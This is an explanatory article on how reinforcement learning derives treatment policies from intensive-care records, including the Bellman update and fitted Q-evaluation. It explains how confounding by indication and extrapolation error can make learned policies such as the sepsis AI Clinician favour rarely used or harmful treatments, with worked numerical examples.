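# Confounding and unsafe extrapolation in medical treatment policies learned from patient records

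## How a treatment policy is learned from patient records

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a recommended treatment. Hospital guidelines contain many such rules, such as starting a drug to raise blood pressure if fluids alone have not raised it. Researchers have also used computers to derive policies from the records of earlier patients, for conditions including HIV, epilepsy and sepsis. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results may arrive late. Intensive care seems to suit this method because staff measure patients constantly and adjust treatment many times a day. But a record contains only the treatment that a clinician chose and what followed, so the computer has to estimate what would have followed from a different choice.

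### One patient as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is an infection that has begun to damage the organs. Clinicians treat the falling blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and every few hours they have to decide again how much of each to give. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out how such care becomes data. They took 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records, and cut each stay into four-hour intervals. An invented patient with a very short stay would look like this:

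| Interval | State (2 of 47 measurements) | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 hours | blood pressure 58, lactate 4.1 | high fluids, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 4–8 hours | blood pressure 61, lactate 3.8 | medium fluids, low vasopressor | 0 |
| 8–12 hours | blood pressure 70, lactate 2.2 | low fluids, low vasopressor | +100 (survived) |

The state is the patient's recorded condition at the start of the interval. The action is the treatment given. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the doses of each of two drugs into five levels, including zero, which makes 25 possible combinations. The reward is a score for what happened next. In their set-up it is zero until the last interval, when it is +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Each row, combined with the state from the next row, gives one training example, written (s, a, r, s′) for state, action, reward and next state.

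The calculation uses only the patient's state, so the state must include anything from the patient's past that still matters. This is harder than it looks. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) compressed the measurements into 100 groups of similar patients, then repeated the grouping, changing only the random starting points. The resulting policies matched the original one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

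### The Q-value and the Bellman update

Most of these algorithms estimate the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the long-term reward expected from giving treatment a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95 and a stay of 13 intervals, the average in the sepsis records, a survival reward of 100 is worth 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51, at admission. Since 21% of those patients died, and death has a reward of −100, ordinary care has a value of about 51 × (0.79 − 0.21), or 30. A policy with a true value above 30 would save more lives, or the same number sooner.

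Nobody can read a Q-value off the record of a single interval, because the reward there is nearly always zero. The algorithm gets round this with the Bellman update, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write in this form:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The value of a treatment now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment in the next state. In the invented patient's first interval, the reward r is 0. Suppose the current estimates for the next state are 40 for medium fluids with a low vasopressor dose, 25 for fluids alone and less for everything else. The target is then 0 + 0.95 × 40 = 38, and the algorithm moves its estimate for the treatment given in the first interval towards 38. It does this for every training example, fits a model to all the targets at once, computes new targets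 from the new model and repeats. With each pass, survival at the end of the stay affects the estimates one interval further back. This procedure is called fitted Q-iteration, and the resulting policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state. The maximum is taken over all 25 treatments, including any that no clinician ever gave in that state.

### Why the learning has to happen offline

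Reinforcement learning classically works by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care* (Liu, Qiao and Altinel, 2021) gives the textbook example of a computer that pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it, starting again each time the pole falls until it learns what works. Nobody can do this with patients. Levine and colleagues consider even a fully trained policy a difficult prospect for clinicians, and using a half-trained one "out of the question". The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which learns a sequence of decisions from stored records alone, without trying anything on patients.

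The clinicians' choices in the records also form a policy, although nobody wrote it down. This clinician policy (called the behaviour policy in the technical literature) describes how often clinicians chose each treatment in each state, expressed as probabilities. If a state occurs 200 times in the records and clinicians gave a low vasopressor dose in 60 of those cases, the probability of that dose in that state is 0.3 under the clinician policy.

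A learned policy is only of interest where it differs from the clinician policy, but those differences cause distribution shift, meaning that the new policy would lead to different states and treatments from those in the records. An unusual dose puts the patient in a slightly unusual state, where the estimates, and therefore the next recommendation, are a little worse. Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem that should be easier, in which the records include the correct decision for every state and the computer only has to copy it. Even then, the guaranteed limit on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of decisions. It grows only in proportion to that number if the learner can act and get the correct answers for the states it reaches. For 13 decisions, the limits are proportional to 169 and 13 times the error rate, respectively. These are worst cases,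 but offline learning cannot correct the drift because, as *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the task does not include correction through further interaction.

### Confounding

Distribution shift would be a problem even if clinicians assigned treatments at random. Confounding arises because they choose treatments for reasons, many of which also affect whether the patient lives. When treatment and outcome share a cause, their association differs from the treatment's effect. The most common kind in hospital records is confounding by indication, which occurs because sicker patients receive more treatment. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of severely ill sepsis patients, who receive fluids earlier than healthier patients but still do worse, so early fluids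 can appear harmful.

The distortion can be large enough to make a helpful drug look harmful. In a hypothetical example, a drug cuts mortality from 50% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% among mildly ill ones. There are 100 patients in each group, and clinicians give the drug to 80 of the severely ill and 20 of the mildly ill. Of the 100 treated patients, 33 die (32 severely ill and 1 mildly ill), compared with 18 of the 100 untreated patients (10 severely ill and 8 mildly ill). The drug therefore appears almost to double mortality. If the records contain severity, comparing treated and untreated patients within each group shows that the drug lowers mortality.

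The best-known medical example runs in the opposite direction. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which was good enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer model and 14,199 patients from the project, 1,542 of whom had died. None of the 46 patient features in the model measured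 the intensity of care, so the benefit of that care appeared as a benefit of asthma.

This model predicted risk and did not choose treatments, but an admission rule built on it would have sent home the patients who had survived because they were admitted. The project also had a more accurate neural network but decided not to use it on patients. The network had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could inspect it for similar patterns. The explanation for the low death rate among patients with asthma was the doctors' judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 meeting abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes it as probable and adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Under either explanation, the low death rate does not mean that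 asthma protects patients.

Repeated decisions complicate adjustment further, because a measurement such as blood pressure at hour eight can be both a reason for the next vasopressor dose and a result of the previous one. Adjusting only for the patient's condition at admission ignores the later values that influenced dosing, while ordinary regression on those values removes part of the earlier dose's effect. In *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023) reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time. Seventeen reported an effect both with adjustment for the condition at admission alone and with proper adjustment for later changes as well. In three of these, the two estimates had opposite directions.

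### What the records must contain

Two conditions have to hold before anybody can learn a treatment policy from records. Every common cause of treatment and outcome must be recorded, and every treatment that the policy considers must have support, meaning that clinicians gave it often enough to similar patients for its results to be estimated. Causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with cause and effect, knows the requirement about causes as conditional exchangeability and the requirement about support as positivity. (Smit and colleagues list a third assumption, consistency, by which a treatment has the same result however the patient came to receive it. They think it often plausible in intensive care.)

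Support is most clearly lacking where good practice allows only one treatment. Liu and colleagues describe patients with severe hyponatraemia, a dangerously low level of sodium in the blood. Physicians always give these patients concentrated saline, so the records contain no severe cases that went untreated or received ordinary saline, and no data for estimating how such patients would fare.

Anyone with the records can check for support by counting how many patients in each state received each treatment. If there were none or only a few, the researcher can drop the treatment or report that the estimate is too unreliable to use. The count depends on how finely the researcher divides the states, so deciding which patients are "similar" takes some judgement, but the check requires no information beyond the records.

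No such check is possible for unrecorded causes. If the invented example above had no severity column, the records would show 33 deaths among 100 treated patients and 18 among 100 untreated ones. A drug that raised mortality from 18% to 33% would produce the same records if it were given at random. No calculation on those figures can distinguish the helpful drug from the harmful one, and records from a million more patients would only make the two percentages more precise. Gottesman and colleagues therefore rely on clinicians to judge, from their knowledge of the disease, whether the data are missing anything that guided the treatment decisions.

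Of the 79 studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed, 25 did not mention the assumption about recorded causes, 54 did not mention positivity, and only seven mentioned all three assumptions. Studies that used reinforcement learning omitted these assumptions more often than those that used the older statistical methods.

### Estimating how a new policy would have done

Once a policy has been learned, the next step is to estimate how well it would have performed, again using old records rather than trying it on patients. This is called off-policy evaluation. The two most important methods here are importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation.

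Importance sampling weights each patient by how likely the new policy would be to give the treatments the patient actually received, relative to how likely clinicians were to give them. Each decision contributes a ratio, which is the probability of the actual treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the clinician policy. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay. Suppose that three patients each went through two decisions between two treatments. At every decision, the new policy gives its preferred treatment with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, while clinicians gave the preferred treatment with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. A patient's weight is then 9 if both treatments received were the preferred one, about 0.43 if only one was, and about 0.02 if neither was.

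| Patient | Received the preferred treatment | Weight after decision 1 | Weight after decision 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both times | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | survived, +100 |
| B | first time only | 3 | 3 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.43 | died, −100 |
| C | never | 0.1/0.7 = 0.14 | 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02 | survived, +100 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would provide as much information as the reweighted records. A common formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It falls from 2.1 patients after one decision to 1.1 after two, so the estimate now depends almost entirely on patient A. The weighted average of the outcomes, without discounting, gives the new policy a value of 91. If A had died, the value would have been −99.6.

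That average uses the weighted form of the method, which divides by the sum of the weights. The plain form divides by the number of patients and gives 286, although no policy in this problem can score above 100. The plain form is right on average over many repetitions, but its individual estimates vary widely. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the weighted form, which is slightly biased but much steadier.

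Real stays involve more than two decisions, so the shrinkage is worse. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, a single disagreement during the stay sets the patient's weight to zero. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, of whom an average of 25 had a weight above zero. They use that count as the effective sample size; the formula above gives the same number or a smaller one. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals against 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

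Importance sampling assumes that the records include patients who received each treatment the new policy might choose, because otherwise there is no one to reweight. It also requires the correct probabilities that clinicians would choose each treatment, which researchers have to estimate from the same records. If clinicians responded to something unrecorded, the estimates omit it and the reweighted result is still confounded.

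Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, avoids the weights. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a small change to fitted Q-iteration. The policy π under evaluation stays fixed, and the target uses the treatment that π recommends in the next state in place of the best one:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

After enough passes, the policy's estimated value is the average Q-value of its recommended treatments at admission. FQE uses some data from every patient. Patient B contributed almost nothing to the importance-sampling estimate after departing from the new policy at the second decision, but FQE can still use B's first decision to estimate what follows the preferred treatment. It estimates what would have happened next from patients like A, who reached a similar state and received the preferred treatment there.

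The fitted model returns a Q-value even if the records contain no patients like A. When the records rarely or never show a treatment in a given state, the error in its Q-value is called extrapolation error, and FQE has no built-in protection against it. The guarantee that Le and colleagues prove assumes that the records cover the states and treatments that policies would bring about, and it weakens as coverage decreases. It also requires a type of model flexible enough to represent the Q-values. A further assumption is that there are no unrecorded causes, because regression on confounded outcomes produces confounded Q-values.

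The accuracy of FQE depends heavily on the data. Tang and Wiens ranked 96 policies for a simulated sepsis patient, for which they could compute each policy's true value. The ranking by FQE had a correlation of 0.89 with the true one, against 0.74 for weighted importance sampling. Their main test was favorable, however, because the simulated clinicians chose treatments at random in 10,000 stays, which gives every treatment support and rules out confounding. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a harder test on 32 tasks with limited data, with 20 policies to score on each. The average correlation between FQE's estimates and the actual results was 0.01. A penalty on overestimated values raised it to 0.37.

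## Why a rarely used treatment can look best

Overestimated Q-values do the most damage when an algorithm chooses a treatment, because it chooses the one with the highest estimate. Confounding can inflate an estimate if the patients who received the treatment were less ill than their records suggest. Extrapolation error can inflate it if so few patients received the treatment that the estimate depends mostly on chance or the shape of the fitted model. Either problem can lead a policy to favour a treatment that clinicians avoided. The two often occur together, so it helps to look at an invented example of each on its own.

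### A drug given mainly to the sickest patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state. Half of them also have a sign of severe illness, such as mottled skin, that clinicians notice at the bedside but do not record. A drug lowers mortality by ten percentage points in both groups, from 60% to 50% among the severely ill and from 20% to 10% among the others. Clinicians give it to 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others.

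| Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Untreated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (500) | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Others (500) | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| All, as the records show them | 500 | 230 (46%) | 500 | 120 (24%) |

An algorithm has only the bottom row. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the drug gets a Q-value of 8 and no drug gets 52, so the learned policy withholds the drug from everybody. Its apparent mortality of 24% is an average in which the severely ill count for only a tenth, because only 50 of the 500 untreated patients had the sign. If clinicians followed the policy, the severely ill would count for half:

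in the records: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

under the policy: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The policy would therefore lead to 400 deaths among the 1,000 patients, compared with 350 under the clinicians' treatment choices and 300 if everyone received the drug.

Off-policy evaluation would not expose the mistake. Clinicians withheld the drug half the time in the recorded state, so importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 2 and each treated patient a weight of 0. The estimate is again 24%, with an effective sample size of 500, which looks excellent. Fitted Q-evaluation also gives 24%.

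Checking for support would not help either, because half of all patients in the recorded state went untreated. Yet the policy recommends withholding the drug from severely ill patients, which clinicians did only one time in ten. If clinicians had treated every severely ill patient, there would be no data on withholding the drug from such patients, but the records would still include 450 untreated patients in this state, with a mortality of 20%.

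Real clinicians may respond to one unrecorded factor as strongly as in the invented example. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) measure the strength of confounding by dividing the probability of a treatment at one value of the hidden factor by its probability at another, and taking the largest result. They removed known variables from the records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and calculated this ratio for each variable. It was 48.2 for age, 13.2 for a cardiac diagnosis, 8.3 for weight and 2.8 for sepsis. The ratio in the invented example, 0.9/0.1 or 9, is within the range for these intensive-care factors, although the measure is a maximum and the typical difference may be much smaller.

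### Twenty-five treatments that work equally well

Now suppose that the records are complete, so there is no confounding, and that 25 treatments all give patients in a given state the same 80% chance of survival. There are again 1,000 patients. Clinicians gave five of the treatments to 180 patients each and the other 20 to five patients each.

With 180 patients, the observed survival rate is usually within a few points of 80%, and the best of the five common treatments will show about 83%. With five patients, it can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. All five survive with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The chance that this happens for at least one of the twenty rare treatments is

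1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)²⁰ = 0.9996

On average, six or seven of them have a perfect record. An algorithm that takes the maximum picks one of these and gives it a Q-value of 100, although its true value is 60.

Each estimate here is unbiased. About a quarter of the rare treatments will look worse than they are, with observed survival of 60% or less, but the algorithm doesn't choose those. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, similarly explains that taking the maximum selects whichever error is optimistic.

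In this example the mistake causes no extra deaths, because the treatments are equally good. But clinicians usually have a reason for avoiding a treatment. If true survival with each of the twenty rare treatments were only 50%, there would still be a 47% chance that at least one of them had five survivors out of five. The policy would then choose that treatment over one with 80% survival.

Unlike an unrecorded sign of illness, this problem can be found by counting the patients who received each treatment. A rule limiting the policy to treatments with enough precedent would exclude the rare ones.

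Real records can be spread about as thinly. In one analysis, Gottesman and colleagues sorted their sepsis patients into 750 states with 25 possible treatments in each, for 18,750 combinations. They learned the policy from 80% of the patients, or roughly 200,000 four-hour intervals, so the average combination had about eleven examples. Clinicians favour some doses over others, so many combinations must have had fewer. A model built from these data gave the learned policy a value of about 70. If every patient survived and stayed for the average 13 intervals, the value would be only about 51. To reach 70, every patient would have to survive and leave after about seven intervals. Gottesman and colleagues treat the figure as a sign of optimistic bias. Part of that bias probably comes from choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value in each of 750 states, when many of the estimates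 rest on few examples.

### How the error reaches earlier decisions

The inflated value of 100 also enters the Bellman targets for decisions made before the patient reaches that state. Take an earlier state in which clinicians gave treatments A and B hundreds of times each. A leads to the state with the 25 treatments, where the true value is 60. B leads to a well-documented state with a value of 70. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no immediate reward, the Q-values are:

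| Treatment | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 × 60 = 57 | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| B | 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 | 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 |

The policy recommends A although B is better. Counting the patients in this state would not reveal the problem, because many patients received each treatment. One interval earlier, the estimated value is about 90 and the true value is about 63.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give a general limit on how the errors build up:

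error after this pass ≤ new fitting error + γ × largest error in the next state after the previous pass

If each of 13 decisions adds a fitting error of at most one point, the total error can reach 9.7 points in the worst case. The fitting error for each decision can also be very large for unfamiliar treatments, because the algorithm never compares its estimates for them with any outcome.

They also show errors spreading in a small grid puzzle. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the records come from a walker who mostly headed for the bottom-right. When the update took the maximum over all possible moves, large errors spread from poorly covered parts of the grid to well-covered ones. Restricting the maximum to moves with enough support in the records kept most of the error where it began.

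### Values for treatments that nobody tried

Every treatment so far had at least five patients. If an algorithm stores its Q-values in a table, a treatment with no patients keeps the starting value the programmer gave it. A neural network instead takes the patient's measurements and a dose as numbers and returns a Q-value for any combination of them, based on patterns in the combinations it was trained on. *For SALE* (2023) describes the Q-value for a combination absent from the training data as "effectively a guess".

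Doses above the recorded range are especially risky. Suppose survival improves steadily as the dose of a drug rises from 0 to 10 units, and no patient received more than 10. A network may predict even better survival at 30 units, even if that dose is toxic. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) distinguishes gaps between recorded actions from the region outside them, where no data limit the growth of the error. In its tests, the recorded actions averaged about 60–80% of the largest possible size, but the actions with the highest Q-values were almost always at the limit of what the system permitted.

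Training can make the guess worse. Because networks are smooth, raising the value of a recorded treatment tends to raise the values of similar treatments that nobody tried. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which an overestimated value enters the training target, the target pushes up the values of similar treatments, and these push up the original overestimate.

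*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows that an algorithm can go wrong even when the records contain only correct decisions. Its example has two states and two actions. In state 1, action A earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action B earns nothing and leads back to state 1. The records contain only these two steps, which are the best possible behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.95, the correct values are 1/(1 − 0.95²), or 10.3, for A in state 1 and 9.7 for B in state 2.

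The algorithm in the example estimates the value of an action from the most similar recorded cases of that action. The records contain only one case of A, so the algorithm also assigns A the value 10.3 in state 2, where nobody tried it. Because 10.3 is higher than 9.7, the policy chooses A in both states, although A yields no reward in state 2.

Here the estimated value of the untried action affects only the final choice of action. In fitted Q-iteration it would also enter the targets, so the value of A would depend on its own overestimate and settle at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, nearly double the correct value. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that with more flexible models the estimates may grow without limit.

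### The experiments that named extrapolation error

The same 2018 paper gave extrapolation error its name. The standard algorithms of the time could in principle learn from data collected by any policy, but in practice researchers mostly used them on data that the learner itself had recently collected. Fujimoto and colleagues took one of these algorithms, known as DDPG, and trained it on stored data to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They did this with three sets of data, each collected by another DDPG learner:

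- For wide coverage, they used a million steps from a learner whose actions included a large amount of random variation.
- For a direct comparison, they trained two learners side by side on identical data, with only one of them controlling the robot.
- For high-quality examples, they used a million steps from a fully trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the learner that had collected the data. The side-by-side comparison is the strongest evidence, because both learners used the same algorithm and data and a large gap still appeared in every trial. A learner in control of the robot tries the actions it overrates, and the lower-than-expected rewards correct its estimates. The offline learner never gets these corrections. When trained on the expert's data, it soon moved towards actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates rose far above the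 rewards it earned.

Confounding cannot explain the failures in the robot experiments, because the data contained the full state of the simulation and so left no causes unrecorded. Results on two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, support the explanation that poor coverage was the problem. On those tasks, 5,000 steps of random movement covered the possibilities well enough, and the same algorithm learned successfully offline.

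A hopping robot can choose from a continuous range of movements at several joints, which leaves far more room for untried actions than a list of 25 dose combinations. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that this contributed to the errors, but point out that their tasks were still small compared with real ones. DDPG is also an old algorithm. Fujimoto and colleagues' own alternative, which considers only actions similar to those in the data, matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task they tried. Later methods penalise unfamiliar actions instead. But in their paper on *ALPACA*, a simulator for Alzheimer's treatment, Brady and Yeh (2026) still call extrapolation error the primary failure mode of offline reinforcement learning. They add that keeping a policy close to what clinicians did limits how far it can go beyond past practice.

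### What more records can correct

Ten times as many records from a hospital that kept the same practice would affect the two invented examples differently. For the drug given mainly to the sickest patients, the two mortality figures would become more precise, but the policy would be just as wrong.

In the example with 25 equally effective treatments, each rare treatment would now have 50 patients. A perfect record would be very unlikely, but the best-looking rare treatment would still have an observed survival rate of about 90%, compared with about 81% for the best-looking common one. The algorithm would usually still choose a rare treatment, but would overestimate its survival rate by about half as much as before. There would still be no data on treatments that nobody had tried.

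To test whether more data would help a neural network, Kumar and colleagues trained another standard algorithm on different amounts of expert data for a simulated running robot. The actual rewards were negative while the Q-values were very large and positive, and a larger data set did not remove the discrepancy. Overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of a small sample, does not seem to explain this, because it should diminish as the sample grows. The additional data came from the same expert and still did not contain the actions that the algorithm overrated.

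More records of the same clinical practice can reduce extrapolation error for treatments that clinicians sometimes use, but not for those they never use. The useful records are of patients in a similar state who received the treatment in question. Confounding persists even with unlimited records of this kind, unless somebody records the missing factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, or assigns the treatment independently of it, as in a randomised trial.

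Pace and colleagues tested this distinction using a sepsis simulator adapted from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). They removed diabetic status from the records, although the simulated clinicians used it in their decisions. To measure the uncertainty due to this hidden cause, they trained several models that all fitted the records but made different assumptions about that cause, and compared the models' Q-values. More records reduced the uncertainty due to limited data but not the disagreement between the models, which rose as the clinicians' choices depended more on diabetic status. The disagreement was greatest for vasopressors, the only treatment in the simulation whose results depended on diabetes.

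An experiment by Pace and colleagues on real intensive-care records suggests that protecting a policy against unsafe extrapolation does not also protect it against confounding. With no variables removed, conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers its estimates for poorly documented treatments, scored 68.2, compared with 65.4 for a policy that simply copied the clinicians. When the researchers hid 14 variables, conservative Q-learning scored 59.3 and the copying policy 59.6, so the advantage disappeared. Adding a penalty based on disagreement between models raised the score to 62.2.

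These scores are off-policy estimates, not results from patients. The evaluation used the hidden variables to correct for confounding, but it could not correct for causes that the hospital had never recorded. Hiding 14 variables also takes useful information away from every policy, which may be why copying the clinicians scored worse too. The loss of the advantage is therefore better evidence of confounding than the fall in the scores.

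### When one remedy makes the other fault worse

Recording the missing cause would solve the problem in the drug example. The algorithm could compare treated and untreated patients separately among the severely ill and the others, and would find that the drug helps both groups. But the estimate for withholding the drug from the severely ill would now depend on 50 patients, when it had seemed to depend on 500. Recording ten such signs, each present or absent, would divide one state into 1,024, with an average of about one of the original 1,000 patients in each. Combining states puts more patients in each, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that this simplification can introduce confounding if it discards a cause of both the treatment and the outcome.

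The effects of the two faults can be hard to separate, even in a simulation. Oberst and Sontag learned a policy from a limited number of simulated sepsis patients, with some variables hidden. Off-policy evaluation rated the policy highly, but it performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) attributes the difference to both unrecorded causes and limited data.

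Nobody can run a learned policy on real patients to check whether it works. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from their sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the usual treatments had low Q-values. The records lacked comparable untreated patients, and the algorithm rated minimal treatment above treatments with known poor results. Counting the untreated patients at this severity would reveal the gap. If clinicians also gave the highest doses to the patients who looked sickest at a given organ-failure score, confounding would have lowered the Q-values of aggressive treatment further, but nobody could calculate by how much from these records.

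## The AI Clinician for sepsis

The AI Clinician was learned from much the same records as the test-case policies that Gottesman and colleagues inspected, but its makers presented it as a possible improvement on doctors' decisions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, published in *Nature Medicine*. On average, the AI Clinician recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than patients received. Three of the paper's five authors (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) also co-wrote the 2018 paper by Gottesman and colleagues, in which they warn about some of the methods behind the AI Clinician.

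### What fluids and vasopressors do

Sepsis widens the blood vessels and can leave too little fluid in the circulation, both of which lower blood pressure. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* explains that vasopressors counteract the widening and intravenous fluids correct the lack of fluid.

*Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, describes how doctors traditionally treat sepsis. They set a target for average arterial pressure, usually above 65 mmHg, and give fluids until more fluid brings no further improvement. They usually give at least 30 mL per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70 kg person. If the pressure is still too low, they start a vasopressor. Patients who reach this point have septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital.

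Doctors disagree about when to stop giving fluids and start vasopressors. Several studies have linked large amounts of fluid to worse survival, but in most of them doctors had chosen the amount, so confounding by indication could explain part of the link. Practice therefore varies widely. This variation is useful for learning a policy because similar patients received different treatments, but only to the extent that it comes from doctors' habits and not from differences between patients that the records leave out.

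### From records to a policy

Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, all from one teaching hospital in Boston, to develop the policy. They kept a second database, the eICU Research Institute Database (eRI), for the final test. It supplied 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. For each patient they extracted 48 variables over as much as 72 hours and divided the time into four-hour intervals. (Averaging measurements over an interval can mix a patient's condition before a treatment with the condition after it.)

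A clustering algorithm sorted the intervals into 750 states, each containing patients with similar measurements. Komorowski and colleagues wanted fine distinctions between patients but avoided using more than 1,000 states because many would then have contained very few patients. They added two final states, death and discharge.

The treatments form the same grid of 25 combinations that Gottesman and colleagues used. Each level above zero contains a quarter of the doses that clinicians gave:

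| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Fluids (mL per 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | up to 0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

When the policy picks a dose level, the recommended dose is the median of the doses in that level. This rules out the extreme doses that a neural network can recommend, because no recommendation can exceed the median of the top level. But the top level for fluids groups 600 mL with three litres, and the patients who received three litres were probably sicker.

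The next step was to count what happened after each treatment. Suppose that clinicians gave a certain treatment 40 times in one state, and that 30 of these patients moved to a state with a value of 70, eight to a state with a value of 20, and two died. The model takes the proportions as probabilities: 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of −100 for death, the Q-value is

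0.05 × (−100) + 0.99 × (0.75 × 70 + 0.20 × 20) = 51

Komorowski and colleagues then used policy iteration to find the best treatment in each state. The algorithm starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. In each state it switches to the treatment with the highest Q-value, then recalculates all the values, and repeats these steps until no switch brings an improvement. Fitted Q-iteration has the same goal but learns from individual examples, whereas policy iteration here uses the table of probabilities. Both methods can overestimate a treatment that only a few recorded patients received.

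### The limit on rare treatments

The AI Clinician has a safeguard against extrapolation error that does not address confounding. Komorowski and colleagues restricted the policy to treatments that clinicians had used fairly often and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. They reasoned that a policy limited to known options is safer where a bad decision can do harm.

A minimum of five is low. If it applies to each treatment in each state, all twenty rare treatments in the earlier example would have met it, because each had five patients.

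Komorowski and colleagues later replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the policy's recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. The team takes this as evidence that the policy does not recommend treatments that doctors almost never chose.

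In the remaining 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the recommended treatment made up 5% or less of what clinicians did. The 13,666 patients in the training data had about 14 intervals each, so an average state contained about 260 intervals, 5% of which is 13. The policy's choice in these states is therefore typically based on about 13 examples or fewer, and was selected because its results looked better than those of as many as 24 alternatives. The exclusion rule prevents the policy from recommending a treatment nobody had tried, but the policy can easily recommend one because the few patients who received it happened to do well.

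In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also used their table of probabilities to simulate 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' own policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%, and the average length of stay was also almost exactly right. These matches are less reassuring than they look, because the simulation draws most heavily on the treatments that clinicians gave most often, where the counts are large. A few badly wrong probabilities for rare treatments would hardly change the averages, but a policy that selects treatments with the highest Q-values could depend on them.

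### The evaluation

Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling. A single disagreement between clinician and policy would normally reduce a patient's weight to zero, so they softened the policy to give its recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%. If clinicians were equally likely to choose the recommended treatment or a particular alternative, a patient who received the alternative once has about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient who always received the recommended treatment. After two such disagreements, the fraction is less than a millionth.

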